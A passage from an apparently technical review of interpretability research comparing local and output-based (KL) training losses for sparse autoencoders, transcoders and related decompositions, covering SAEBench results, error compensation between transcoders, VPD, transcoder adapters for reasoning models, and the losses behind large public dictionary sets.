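ReLU SAEs improved substantially on sparse probing and RAVEL but got substantially worse at spurious correlation removal. The TopK changes were smaller and less consistent. For spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, Karvonen's main results come from switching off 20 features. Using the best number of features for each SAE made the TopK gains larger, mostly in the wider dictionaries, but the ReLU SAEs still got worse. Chen and colleagues' largest gain on spurious correlation removal also came at the best setting, with a TopK SAE and an adapted model.

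Even the TopK gains depend on how the SAE was trained before the finetune. After finetuning, the existing SAEs from SAEBench, which had been trained on shuffled activations, improved on both of these tasks, while the SAEs that Karvonen trained from scratch on unshuffled text got slightly worse on both. The effects are small and change sign, so results on these tasks aren't a good reason to choose or reject the finetune for a TopK SAE.

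The pattern is clearer for the end-to-end SAEs, which were trained on the combined loss throughout. At similar cross-entropy, they scored notably lower than the local SAEs on four tasks. If anything, the comparison slightly favours the end-to-end SAEs, since they were trained on 500 million tokens and the local ones on 475 million.

These results complicate the claim in Apollo Research's summary of the GPT-2 small study that end-to-end SAEs have "no cost to interpretability". They don't refute it, because the earlier evidence came from how well a language model could explain individual features, and Karvonen doesn't list that test among the ones where end-to-end SAEs did worse. A feature can respond to an easily described kind of text and still be of little use for changing one attribute without disturbing another. Karvonen also used a different loss, with squared error at the SAE's own layer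 instead of terms at later layers.

### Possible reasons for the lower scores

Karvonen suspects that the unshuffled text is the cause, since each update used about a thousand related tokens. But the local SAEs trained on the same text and scored higher, so it can fully explain the gap only if it harms KL training more than local training.

That is possible, because the KL gradient passes through all the later layers, and how sensitive the output is to each direction depends on the passage. A KL gradient from one passage could therefore estimate the average gradient less accurately than a squared-error gradient does. The batch-size comparison described earlier can't settle this, because it only covered finetuning. Karvonen suggests varying the batch size in full end-to-end runs, which would test this properly.

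*My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs*, an older post about a one-layer language model, also gives a little evidence that shuffling matters less than people assume. It ranks shuffling last of five ingredients, with the comment "not important?". But that ranking is based on sparsity and loss recovered, and end-to-end SAEs do well on those metrics anyway.

Karvonen also suggests that end-to-end SAEs score lower because they are more faithful to the model, whose own representations may be more entangled than the tidy, separate features that score well on SAEBench. This is plausible for spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, which measure how switching off features affects a classifier. The classifier's inputs are activations at the SAE's layer, so neither score depends on what the model does with those activations afterwards.

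The benchmark is harder to blame in the case of RAVEL, which judges an edit by what the model then outputs. An SAE trained on the output should do well on that test, yet it scored lower. When an edit with a local SAE changes the country Paris is in but not the language, the later layers of the unmodified model are reading the two separately. If so, the model itself makes the distinction, and a dictionary that mixes the two fails to capture something that affects the output. One test isn't enough to settle this, but it makes me doubt that the lower scores are mostly the benchmark's fault.

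Karvonen also raises a third possibility, that end-to-end training finds different features with about the same effect on the output. This is likely given the results on GPT-2 small, where KL-only SAEs shared few features with local SAEs or with each other. Squared error at the SAE's own layer should keep the features closer to the local ones, but half of the combined loss still comes from the output. The short finetune starts from features already learned in local training. If this explanation is right, the finetune should get most of the gain in cross-entropy while changing the SAEBench scores less than full end-to-end training does, which is roughly what happened with the TopK SAEs trained from scratch.

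Karvonen offers two explanations for the difference between ReLU and TopK. ReLU SAEs start with worse reconstructions, so they have more to gain, and L1 shrinkage may have led them to learn less faithful features, which KL training can then improve. Shrinkage alone could explain the gain on RAVEL, where the strength of a feature affects how far an edit moves the output. It explains the gain on sparse probing less well, because a classifier trained on one feature can adjust for an activation that is too small by a constant amount, and the controller kept the number of active features about the same. Probing more likely improved because features had begun to respond to somewhat different tokens. Neither explanation accounts for the worse results on spurious correlation removal.

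### Use in circuit tracing

Karvonen sees the clearest benefit in circuit tracing, where a researcher estimates how much each feature contributes to an output. Whatever the SAE fails to reproduce goes into an "error node", which often accounts for a large share of the effect and can't be interpreted. Finetuning should shrink that share, since it lowers the error's total effect on the next-token distribution.

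How much the finetune helps in a given case is uncertain. A circuit usually concerns one narrow choice, such as predicting "are" rather than "is", and on GPT-2 small, greatly reducing the cross-entropy increase didn't reliably improve results on that kind of test. Measuring the error node's share before and after finetuning, over a range of tasks, would answer the question directly.

### The finetune on transcoders

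In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) applied Karvonen's idea to skip-transcoders, another kind of dictionary. A skip-transcoder is a transcoder with an added linear path from the MLP's input to its output. They trained theirs on SmolLM2-135M, a small open model, with 32 active features per token. In the binary version, every active feature has the value 1, so active features can't vary in strength.

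They found that finetuning with a KL loss can improve the model's performance when the transcoder replaces its MLP. They also ran sparse probing before and after, with three seeds for each result:

| MLP layer | Ordinary, before | Ordinary, after | Binary, before | Binary, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.4 | 69.1 | 64.5 | 64.0 |
| 9 | 60.3 | 60.4 | 66.9 | 67.8 |
| 18 | 64.7 | 66.4 | 68.2 | 68.9 |
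| 27 | 74.7 | 74.5 | 76.4 | 77.3 |

Finetuning barely changed the scores. The largest difference, 1.7 points for the ordinary transcoder at layer 18, is smaller than the 2.1-point standard error of the score before finetuning. This agrees with Karvonen's result on TopK SAEs and extends it to transcoders and a different model, though on only one SAEBench task.

In Quirke and colleagues' results for this task, binary transcoders were already ahead of ordinary ones at layers 9, 18 and 27 before any finetuning, and behind at layer 0 both before and after. These scores don't fit the paper's statement that binary transcoders did worse until finetuning reversed the order.

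## A four-layer model, 2026: output-trained transcoders in every MLP layer

Quirke and colleagues replaced one MLP at a time with a skip-transcoder, leaving the rest of the model intact. Tracing a computation from input to output usually requires replacing every MLP, which exposes each transcoder to the others' errors. Bushnaq and colleagues studied what output training does in that setting. Their group includes Dan Braun, first author of the 2024 study of GPT-2 small.

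The language model has four layers and 67 million parameters. More than half of the parameters are in the embedding table, and the layers hold 28 million, a third as many as GPT-2 small's layers. On text from the Pile, a large public collection, the model's cross-entropy loss is 2.71, a perplexity of 15.

The transcoders use BatchTopK, have about 4,000 or 32,000 features, and were trained on 500 million tokens. Some are per-layer, with each imitating one MLP, and others are cross-layer. For each type, Bushnaq and colleagues trained one group on local MSE and another on the KL divergence at the model's output. The KL-trained transcoders use no MSE term, and they need no sparsity penalty because BatchTopK already fixes the sparsity.

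### Clean inputs, carried errors and single layers

With clean inputs, every transcoder receives the original model's activations, so an error in the first transcoder affects the output but not the second transcoder's encoder. With carried errors, that error also reaches the second transcoder's encoder. The third condition replaces one MLP at a time and averages the damage over the four layers.

Researchers use transcoders in more than one of these ways. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a cross-layer transcoder can match a model's activations on a given prompt exactly if researchers freeze the original attention patterns and normalisation statistics and add a correction for each layer's error. When the transcoder's outputs fully replace the activations, the top prediction matches the original model's on only about half of prompts from the Pile.

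Bushnaq and colleagues trained per-layer transcoders on KL under each of the three conditions, then tested them under the others. These are the increases in cross-entropy:

| Trained with | Tested as trained | Tested another way |
|---|---|---|
| Clean inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5, with carried errors |
| Carried errors | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2, with clean inputs |
| One layer at a time | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99, with all four inserted |

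An increase of 0.18 multiplies perplexity by 1.2, while an increase of 2.9 to 3.5 multiplies it by 18 to 33, which raises this model's perplexity from 15 to between 270 and 500. Both tests use the same transcoders and differ only in whether the encoders read activations that contain earlier errors. Cross-layer transcoders showed the same pattern.

### How transcoders compensate for each other

Bushnaq and colleagues conclude from the mismatch that the transcoders learn to correct each other's systematic errors as well as perform their own MLPs' computations.

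A small example shows how. Take a model with two MLPs and a residual stream that holds a single number, which starts at 1. The first MLP adds 1, making 2. The second adds half of what it reads, which is another 1, so the output is 3. Now suppose that the first transcoder manages to add only 0.6. The second transcoder multiplies its input by a weight w, and output training sets w so that the output is 3 again:

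clean inputs: 1 + 0.6 + 2w = 3, so w = 0.7

carried errors: 1 + 0.6 + 1.6w = 3, so w = 0.875

The true weight is 0.5. The outputs in each condition are:

| Second transcoder | Both inserted, clean inputs | Both inserted, carried errors | Second one alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy, w = 0.5 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 3 |
| Trained with clean inputs, w = 0.7 | 3 | 2.72 | 3.4 |
| Trained with carried errors, w = 0.875 | 3.35 | 3 | 3.75 |

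With both transcoders in place, an exact copy of the second MLP gives the worst output, because it does not correct the first transcoder's error. Output training therefore makes the second transcoder differ from its MLP. Someone reading its weight would conclude that the original MLP responds 40% or 75% more strongly than it does.

The example understates the problem, because in it even the mismatched transcoders do better than the exact copy as long as both are inserted. In the experiment, transcoders trained together did much worse in the mismatched tests than separately trained transcoders did when inserted together, so the adjustments learned in joint training must go beyond a change of scale. BatchTopK is one likely reason, because a shifted input can change which features are active as well as how strongly, so a correction may disappear or appear where it isn't needed. The loss also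 constrains only the combined effect of the four transcoders, so two of them can make large errors that cancel.

The reported increases give some evidence that errors cancel when transcoders are trained together. By the quadratic formula for small errors, unrelated errors in four layers should together do about four times the average damage of one. For the transcoders trained one at a time, that predicts an increase of 0.52 to 0.76. The actual increase was 0.56 to 0.99, so their errors mostly added up, with some compounding. The transcoders trained together on clean inputs reached 0.18 with all four in place, about the same as a single transcoder trained alone. Joint training is unlikely to have made each one four times better at imitating its own MLP, because the separately trained transcoders were optimised only for that. Most of the gain probably comes from the transcoders compensating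 for each other's errors.

Work on other models shows that errors don't always add up to serious damage. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026), both per-layer and cross-layer transcoders kept a vision model close to its original performance when they replaced only late layers, but performance fell when they replaced all layers for all tokens. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLPs of an image generator, and the images stayed qualitatively the same.

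*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) found a result closer to the mismatch here. Without one loss term, hidden-state errors stayed low, but KL rose substantially when the adapters were used in only some layers.

A researcher who only runs the replacement model with carried errors might accept transcoders that need those errors, since 0.32 is a fairly small increase. But tracing a computation usually involves switching features off to see what changes, which gives later transcoders inputs unlike those they trained on. Transcoders that fail when the errors in their input disappear may also respond badly to these inputs. Even if they don't, their features describe how the replacement model gets its answer, which may not be how the original does.

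### The price of training one layer at a time

Training one layer at a time gave the most robust transcoders, but it also takes the most compute. When four transcoders train together, a single extra forward pass and a single backward pass serve all of them. When they train separately, each needs its own pair. Counting operations as before, for per-layer dictionaries of 4,096 features and in millions of floating-point operations (MFLOP) per token:

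| Training | MFLOP for all four | Relative to local |
|---|---|---|
| Local MSE | 208 | 1 |
| KL, all four together | 468 | 2.3 |
| KL, one layer at a time | 1,072 | 5.2 |

The last row assumes the four runs share one clean pass. With 32,768 features, updating the dictionaries takes most of the compute, and the ratios fall to 1.2 and 1.7.

It isn't clear what benefit the factor of 5.2 brings, because Bushnaq and colleagues tested only KL-trained transcoders in the three conditions. A locally trained transcoder learns its MLP's response to clean inputs and isn't trained to compensate for other transcoders' errors, so it should also be fairly robust. It would probably do more damage when inserted alone, since KL training directly penalizes that damage. The outcome is harder to predict when all four are inserted.

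### Seed consistency

Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders with about 4,000 features, 16 of them active per token, from five random starts and averaged the best-match cosine similarities between runs:

| Transcoder | Local MSE | KL |
|---|---|---|
| Per-layer | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer | 0.61 | 0.35 |

The untrained vectors score about 0.13, so KL training removes more than half of the per-layer transcoders' consistency above that level. KL-only SAEs on GPT-2 small had the same weakness.

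The per-layer KL transcoders in this test were trained one layer at a time, according to the paper's list of runs, so they had no neighbours to compensate for and compensation can't explain their low score. They are also the most robust transcoders in the insertion tests, yet a second training run produces rather different features. A researcher who wants to treat each feature as a unit of the original model needs both robustness and consistent features across runs, and training on KL one layer at a time provides only robustness.

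Part of the difference between runs may be harmless, since KL lets a feature's direction include components that don't affect the output. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can also divide its effect among its own layer and any later ones. Different divisions may give nearly the same output, which could be why cross-layer transcoders are less consistent than per-layer transcoders under both losses. However, the KL versions of the cross-layer transcoders were trained together on clean inputs, so compensation may also have lowered their consistency score.

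### Intruder detection

Transcoders trained on KL also scored lower on intruder detection than locally trained ones, so the texts that activate their features have less in common.

That doesn't contradict the results on GPT-2 small, where output training made no detectable difference to interpretability at equal L0. Those SAEs also had MSE terms at later layers, and the KL-only SAEs weren't tested for interpretability. Compensation might explain some of the lower score here. A feature that corrects another transcoder's errors will be active wherever those errors occur, and there is no reason to expect the texts where they occur to share a theme. End-to-end SAEs also mostly scored worse than local ones on SAEBench, though with a different loss and on different tasks.

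Local training seems to have its own weakness, feature splitting. Bushnaq and colleagues matched features between dictionaries of different sizes, counting a cosine similarity above 0.5 as a match. For per-layer transcoders trained on local MSE, 57% of the features in the 4,000-feature dictionary had more than one match in the 32,000-feature one. This suggests that the larger dictionary had split many features into narrower versions. The comparison doesn't include KL-trained transcoders, so it can't show whether output training reduces the splitting.

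### An output loss with random and adversarial removal

The main subject of the paper is a different method that also trains on KL at the output. Adversarial parameter decomposition, which Bushnaq and colleagues abbreviate to VPD, splits the model's own weights into parts instead of training a new network to imitate an MLP. It writes each weight matrix as

W ≈ Σ u v′

where every part reads the activations along one direction, v, and writes along another, u. (The prime turns v into a row, so that each product is a matrix.) The 24 matrices in the model's attention and MLP blocks start with 38,912 parts between them. About 10,000 end up in use, and an average of 205 matter on any one token.

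For each part and token, a second network estimates an importance g between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies the part by a number m between g and 1. A part with an importance of 1 therefore always stays in full, while a part with an importance of 0 can be present, absent or anything in between, and the output is supposed to stay the same regardless.

The loss measures KL with the altered weights in place, first for random values of m and then for values an optimiser has chosen to maximise the KL. Other terms keep the importances low, penalise parts that matter on too many tokens, and keep the sum of the parts close to the original matrix.

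This training makes compensation much harder to learn. Each step alters a random subset of the 24 matrices, so the errors elsewhere in the model keep changing and a part can't depend on any particular one. The parts also keep the form of the original computation, whereas a transcoder has its own architecture and can compute a quite different function.

VPD increased cross-entropy by 0.32 to 0.42 under all three conditions, far less than the mismatched transcoders did. Transcoders could do better than VPD when tested under the condition they were trained in. On clean inputs, their increases were 0.23 with 16 active features and 0.18 with 32. Bushnaq and colleagues regard this gap as an expected result of VPD not learning to compensate.

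VPD also seems to preserve intermediate activations better than its loss requires. The loss has no term for them, but VPD's squared error on them was 0.41, compared with 0.33 for a version trained on them directly. An output loss therefore doesn't have to produce brittle components. Whether it does depends largely on whether training keeps changing which other parts of the model are intact.

However, the similar results in all three conditions are weaker evidence of faithfulness than they appear. A perfect copy would do no damage in any condition, but an imperfect one should do much less when it affects only one MLP. This was true of the transcoders trained singly, but VPD's damage hardly falls. In the paper, keeping only the parts of all 24 matrices with an importance above zero raises the loss by 0.23, from 2.71 to 2.94. This increase is smaller than those in the MLP tests, even though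 it involves the attention blocks as well. The two results may come from different evaluation text, but VPD's parts could also depend on each other to some extent.

VPD is also vulnerable when m is optimised to do as much damage as possible. The KL is 0.83 after 20 steps, 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160, so some ways of removing supposedly unimportant parts still ruin the output.

### How fair are the baselines?

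Bushnaq and colleagues had an interest in VPD doing well. They announced it as the latest work in their "Parameter Decomposition agenda" and said it compares "somewhat favourably" with transcoders. In the paper's main comparison, VPD does less damage to the output at a given sparsity than transcoders trained on local MSE. Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the study, acknowledges in the web version that this comparison is arguably unfair to transcoders, because VPD is trained on the output. When both are trained on the output, VPD no longer has a consistent lead.

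The three-condition test also favours VPD. As the paper points out, VPD's random removals produce patterns that resemble both clean inputs and carried errors. Each transcoder, however, was trained under only one condition.

Training differs even more. VPD trained for 400,000 steps on batches of 64 sequences of 512 tokens, or about 13 billion tokens, 26 times the transcoders' 500 million. Each of those steps also takes several passes through the model. On GPT-2 small, the SAE trained on KL was still improving slightly at 800 million tokens, so 500 million may not be enough for KL-trained transcoders, even in a model this small. For intruder detection, Bushnaq and colleagues ignored VPD parts with an importance below 0.1, which drastically improved VPD's scores. They argue that such weak activations hardly affect the model's performance, since dropping them raises the loss only from 2.94 to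 2.95. A similar filter might have helped the transcoders too.

None of this easily explains the mismatch. An undertrained transcoder should do poorly in every condition, but these do well in one and very badly in another. Longer training might even worsen the mismatch by giving the transcoders more time to adapt to one another. The authors' interest in VPD is also less likely to bias the comparison between transcoders trained on KL and on local MSE, because VPD isn't part of it.

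The model's small size is a more serious limitation. In a model with dozens of layers, errors can accumulate over more layers and each transcoder has more neighbours to compensate for, so the mismatch could be larger. But each transcoder would also have less influence on the output, which could make particular corrections harder to learn. Four layers are too few to tell which effect would be stronger.

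The comparison also lacks transcoders trained by switching at random between the three conditions. If these were nearly as stable as VPD, changing the training routine would be enough to fix the brittleness without decomposing the weights. Adding a local MSE term to the KL might also help, since it directly penalises a transcoder for departing from its own MLP.

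## Transcoders for comparing and tracing models, 2026: losses that mix local and output terms

Bushnaq and colleagues left two remedies for compensation between transcoders untried. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* uses both on a seven-billion-parameter model. It changes which layers are sparse from one training step to the next, and it penalises errors in the model's internal activations.

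The aim is to find out what reasoning training changes inside a model. The base model is Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The target is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a version of the base model that DeepSeek trained on 800,000 examples from its R1 reasoning model. A transcoder adapter imitates the difference between the two models' MLPs at one layer:

target MLP(x) ≈ base MLP(x) + T(x)

T is a transcoder with ReLU features and is unrelated to the low-rank adapters that Chen and colleagues used. Each of the replacement model's 28 layers has the target's attention block, the base model's MLP and an adapter with 8,192 features, which is the only part that is trained.

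The researchers wanted to generate whole answers with this replacement model, switch features off and see how the answers changed. An answer can be thousands of tokens long, and each token depends on the ones before it, so errors that look harmless on one token can build up. This is a good reason to include an output term despite the extra compute.

### Three terms in one loss

The first term is the KL divergence between the target's output and the replacement model's, with all 28 adapters in place. The second compares the activations after every layer k, which are hₖ in the target and ĥₖ in the replacement model:

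Σ ‖ĥₖ − hₖ‖² / ‖hₖ‖²

Dividing by the squared length keeps layers with long activation vectors from dominating the sum. For the adapter at layer k, the layer-k term works much like a local loss. But ĥₖ also contains the errors of all earlier adapters, so the term trains those adapters too, as the later-layer MSE of Braun and colleagues did.

The third term, the bridging loss, runs one model up to layer k, feeds the activation through the other model's remaining layers, and takes the KL between the result and the target's normal output. It does this in both directions, replacement to target and target to replacement. The output KL, the activation error and each direction of the bridging loss have equal weight. An L1 penalty keeps the features sparse.

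Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) devised the bridging loss for a different purpose in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained transformers with mostly zero weights, which makes circuits easier to trace, and wanted to use such a model to explain an ordinary dense one. The two models represent information differently, so Gao and colleagues trained "bridges" to translate between them before every attention and MLP block. Adapters don't need bridges because the replacement model and the target share an activation space.

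The evidence from the bridged models was preliminary. In one of two examples, Gao and colleagues changed the part of a four-layer sparse model that records whether a string began with a single or double quotation mark. When they carried that change across the bridge, the dense model's probability of closing the string with the other mark rose steeply. The effect was weaker in the second example.

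### Why one switch can stand in for many

Each layer of the replacement model can be either true or sparse, so a model with L layers has 2^L possible mixtures, or about 268 million for 28 layers. If each adapter imitates its own layer faithfully, all of these mixtures should work. The bridging loss covers only the 54 mixtures with a single switch between true and sparse layers, which can happen at 27 places and in either direction. Gao and colleagues call this a first-order approximation of training on all the mixtures.

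The reason it can work is that small errors roughly add up. Let cⱼ be the change in the model's output scores that the adapter at layer j causes. A mixture's total change is then the sum of cⱼ over its sparse layers. Output KL with every adapter in place constrains only the full sum, so errors can cancel. Passing the replacement model's activation to the target at layer k constrains the partial sum

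Pₖ = c₁ + … + cₖ

for every k. Since cₖ = Pₖ − Pₖ₋₁, each layer's own contribution must be small if all the partial sums are small, which leaves little to cancel.

The approximation gets worse with more switches because what remains of each partial sum can accumulate. It also fails for large errors because they can change which features are active in later adapters.

Calculating both directions at every layer would take about 57 full passes through a model per training step, by the earlier way of counting. Training instead uses one randomly chosen layer per step, which reduces the average to about 5 passes, 3 of them for output KL and activation error. A purely local loss would need fewer than 2, for the target and the base model's MLPs. These figures leave out the adapters' own compute.

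Training used 50,000 reasoning transcripts, about 380 million tokens in total, with one transcript per step. Each of the 28 layers was therefore the switching point about 1,800 times.

### How closely the adapters match

The researchers trained five sets of adapters with different sparsity penalties. L0 here is the average per layer:

| Replacement model | Top prediction differs from target's | Answers cut off for repetition |
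|---|---|---|
| No adapters | 28.5% | 31.6% |
| Adapters, L0 of 0.1 | 13.6% | 12.0% |
| Adapters, L0 of 10 | 9.2% | 3.3% |
| Base MLPs finetuned on KL | 8.5% | 1.2% |

The last row has no sparsity restriction and indicates how close a model can get with this training data. The data came from a different reasoning model than the target's own. With about ten active features per layer, the adapters come within 0.7 percentage points of the last row. They also typically recover 50% to 90% of the accuracy that reasoning training added on four mathematics and science benchmarks.

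Agreement on single tokens isn't enough for this use, as the second column shows. The target falls into repetition in only 0.2% of answers. Moving from the densest adapters to the sparsest raises the single-token error by half but makes repetition nearly four times as common.

These results don't carry over directly to ordinary transcoders, which have to approximate a whole MLP. Here, the base model's MLPs still do most of the computation, so the model stays fairly capable even with a poor adapter.

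### The one ablation

KL was always lower when adapters replaced only some of the target's layers than when they replaced all of them, the opposite of what happened with the jointly trained transcoders in the four-layer model. But the bridging loss trains on exactly the mixtures produced by replacing the first few or last few layers. Replacing a single middle layer is a more independent test because it requires two switches, and KL was lower there too.

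In the ablation mentioned earlier, removing the bridging loss raised KL. The rise was largest when adapters replaced the target's last layers. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* interprets this as evidence that the bridging loss helps the adapters' outputs fit into later computation.

That explanation doesn't fit the last layers well, because no true layers follow the adapters there. More likely, the late adapters were fitted to inputs containing errors from the earlier ones and did badly on clean activations. If the errors just added up and cancelled over the whole model, the first k layers and the remaining 28 − k would contribute equal and opposite errors, and replacing either group would do the same damage.

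The ablation measures what the bridging loss adds to a loss that already contains output KL and activation error. It doesn't measure the effect of the output term, because the study doesn't compare the adapters with a version trained only on activation error or, better still, a purely local one. The share of the match in the table that comes from output training is therefore unknown.

The interpretability results also lack a comparison with adapters trained on a local loss, which might have scored higher or lower. GPT-4o-mini was given a description of a feature and had to tell texts that activate the feature from texts that don't. Scores were 0.82 to 0.84 for the texts that activate a feature most, compared with 0.80 for MLP neurons and 0.50 for guessing. For texts sampled evenly from all those that activate a feature, scores were lower, at 0.69 to 0.73, and there is no matching figure for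 neurons.

### Using the adapters to study hesitation

Reasoning models often produce hesitation words such as "Wait" partway through their output. The researchers traced this behavior with adapters that have 1.4 active features per layer, or about 39 per token across the model. They found 4,812 features that promote hesitation words and 811 that respond to fixed positions in the prompt's formatting. Together these are 2.4% of all adapter features.

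Removing both groups reduced "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 occurrences per 1,000 tokens and shortened the average answer from 7,800 tokens to 3,500. Accuracy held steady on three of the four benchmarks and fell from 26% to 20% on the fourth, a set of competition problems. Adding only these features to the model without adapters raised the rate of "wait" from near zero to 8.2 per 1,000 tokens.

These experiments changed the replacement model, so the researchers also tried suppressing the features in the target model. Subtracting the features' full contribution made the target model's output incoherent. Subtracting half of it shortened the answers and slightly reduced their accuracy. The researchers suspect that the adapters' encoders were receiving unfamiliar inputs. Even with a bridging loss, then, an intervention that works in the replacement model may need adjusting before it works in the target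 model.

### Reconstruction and replacement

Circuit tracing also depends on the whole replacement model. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) ask whether researchers need transcoders to trace circuits or could use an MLP's own neurons. They distinguish two ways a sparse imitation can be good.

Reconstruction is how closely the imitation matches the true output y of each MLP. Shabalin and Piotrowski measure it by the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

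FVU = Σ ‖y − ŷ‖² / Σ ‖y − ȳ‖²

where ŷ is the imitation's output and ȳ is the average of y. A perfect copy scores 0, and always predicting the average scores 1. Replacement is how well the model as a whole matches the original once the imitations are in place, measured by KL and by how often the two models' top predictions agree. They care about replacement because a replacement model should be able to explain behaviour on its own and respond to changes as the original would.

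The models they study have gated MLPs, in which the activation of neuron i is

aᵢ = σ(gᵢ) uᵢ

where gᵢ and uᵢ are two different weighted sums of the input and σ is a smoother relative of ReLU. Because aᵢ can be strongly positive or strongly negative, Shabalin and Piotrowski count each neuron as two features, one for each sign. They keep the k largest activations on each token, with k between 32 and 128, and set the others to zero. The result is a sparsified MLP, in effect a narrow transcoder that nobody had to train.

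### A correction trained on KL

Without further changes, sparsified MLPs do badly. On Gemma 3 4B, their KL is high and their FVU is above 1. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore pass the output y′ of each sparsified MLP through a trained linear map:

ŷ = W y′ + b

A second version adds a linear path from the MLP's input, and a third also adds a learned contribution from each active neuron. All three train for 10,000 steps, or at most 164 million tokens, on a loss that combines each layer's FVU with the KL at the output. The KL is scaled to the size of the local error, as in Karvonen's short finetune of SAEs.

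The linear map alone brings KL below that of the transcoders, as it does on the other models tested, but its FVU is substantially higher than theirs. The additions in the second and third versions lower FVU but leave KL unchanged. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction without affecting the model's behaviour.

This comparison is confounded because the sparsified MLPs had a correction trained on KL and the transcoders had none. A similar linear correction helped Karvonen's SAE, so it would probably have improved the transcoders too. The linear map was also never trained on FVU alone, so it is unclear how much of the improvement in KL came from the output term and how much from having a trainable map.

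Four runs would be enough to separate the effects, with sparsified MLPs and transcoders given the same linear map and each trained once on FVU and once on FVU plus KL. Testing the maps one layer at a time would also help, since maps that share an output loss might learn to compensate for each other. Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge that they tested faithfulness only through derivatives, not interventions.

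A smaller result gives cleaner evidence that KL and FVU can disagree. In one kind of transcoder, each feature belongs to one neuron and can be active only when that neuron is among the strongest on the token. These transcoders had slightly lower KL than ones that were only initialized from the neurons' directions, despite a higher FVU. Neither kind had a KL-trained correction, so the disagreement doesn't depend on an output loss.

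Results for circuits are mixed. The replacement score measures how complete a traced circuit is, and Shabalin and Piotrowski class it as a measure of reconstruction. With 10 to 100 active features per token, Google DeepMind's public transcoders for Gemma 3 scored higher than neurons, but TopK transcoders did not.

### Transcoder features that copy neurons

The confound doesn't affect the findings about individual features, because they don't rely on the KL-trained correction. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder both closely match those of the same neuron, usually with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7. Two thirds of the way through Gemma 3 27B, neuron features make up 37% of the dictionary and 83% of all feature activations. In the one-billion-parameter version, the figures are 6% and 58%. Early layers have far fewer neuron features.

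To see whether the other features describe the MLP's computation, they compared derivatives. A transcoder's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of its output with respect to its input, is a sum over the active features:

J = Σ d eᵀ

where d is a feature's decoder direction and e its encoder direction. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between this matrix and the MLP's own Jacobian is about 0.3. Neuron features alone reach the same value, and the rest reach only about 0.05. The test somewhat favours neuron features, because the MLP's Jacobian is itself a sum over neurons. It also describes only the response to very small changes. Still, a feature that captured a real part of the MLP's computation ought to contribute something.

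Results vary more when a transcoder is retrained from another random start. In a TopK transcoder with 32,000 features, about 9,800 recurred, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. With a million features, 22,000 recurred, and fewer than half of those were neuron features. A JumpReLU transcoder with 262,000 features had 67,000 that recurred but only 13,000 neuron features, so at least four fifths of the recurring features were not neuron features. This contradicts the paper's broader claim that only neuron features recur across seeds.

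Transcoders also represent some things that neurons don't. For each of 1,500 common two-word phrases, such as "social security", Shabalin and Piotrowski selected the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected the phrase in Gemma 3 4B. The text that most strongly activated the transcoder feature contained the phrase 76% of the time, while the text that most strongly activated the neuron almost never did. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the original model represents such phrases as separate units.

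If many of the remaining features have little effect on the output, that supports the original argument for downstream losses, which is that a local loss uses capacity on patterns the model hardly needs. An output loss might then produce more neuron features, or it might find other directions with the same effect, as KL-only training did on GPT-2 small. Counting neuron features in the same transcoder before and after a short finetune on KL would help show which of these happens.

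## How makers of large public dictionaries spend a fixed budget

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with Google DeepMind's transcoders for Gemma 3, which belong to Gemma Scope 2, one of a few very large sets of dictionaries. Most interpretability researchers can't afford to train on this scale, so they work with features whose training loss somebody else chose, nearly always the local one.

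### The losses behind five large sets

Three of the sets date from 2024. OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-4 use TopK, and Karvonen gives the loss for that design as squared error, often with an extra term that discourages dead features. Llama Scope also trained TopK SAEs on squared error. For the first Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues trained JumpReLU SAEs on

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₀

where ‖h‖₀ is the number of active features. Unlike an L1 penalty, this one charges nothing for the size of an activation, so it doesn't cause shrinkage.

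*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, March 2025) describes Anthropic's cross-layer transcoders. Their loss adds up the squared error at every MLP and includes a sparsity penalty that levels off for large activations. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), which Google DeepMind announced on 19 December (Google DeepMind, 2025), also used squared error at first, plus a penalty on the squared distance between the number of active features and a target. The team then finetuned "a select few" dictionaries on squared error plus KL.

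| Set | Date | Main loss | Output-based finetune |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-4 | 2024 | Squared error, TopK | None reported |
| Gemma Scope | August 2024 | Squared error, L0 penalty | None reported |
| Llama Scope | 2024 | Squared error, TopK | None reported |
| Anthropic's cross-layer transcoders | March 2025 | Squared error over all MLPs, sparsity penalty | None reported |
| Gemma Scope 2 | December 2025 | Squared error, L0 target | A select few |

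Publication dates partly explain this pattern. Braun and colleagues published end-to-end training in May 2024, but the short finetune did not appear until March 2025, so of the sets here, only the makers of Gemma Scope 2 could have taken it into account when planning.

McDougall and colleagues don't say which dictionaries they finetuned, and their evaluations don't compare those dictionaries with versions that weren't finetuned. The largest use of the method so far therefore provides no evidence about whether it helps.

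### The reasons their makers give

Lieberum and colleagues wanted SAEs at every layer and sublayer because they consider full coverage essential for circuit analysis. Full coverage and stored activations both favour the local loss, but treating them as reasons against an output loss is an inference, because Lieberum and colleagues don't present them that way.

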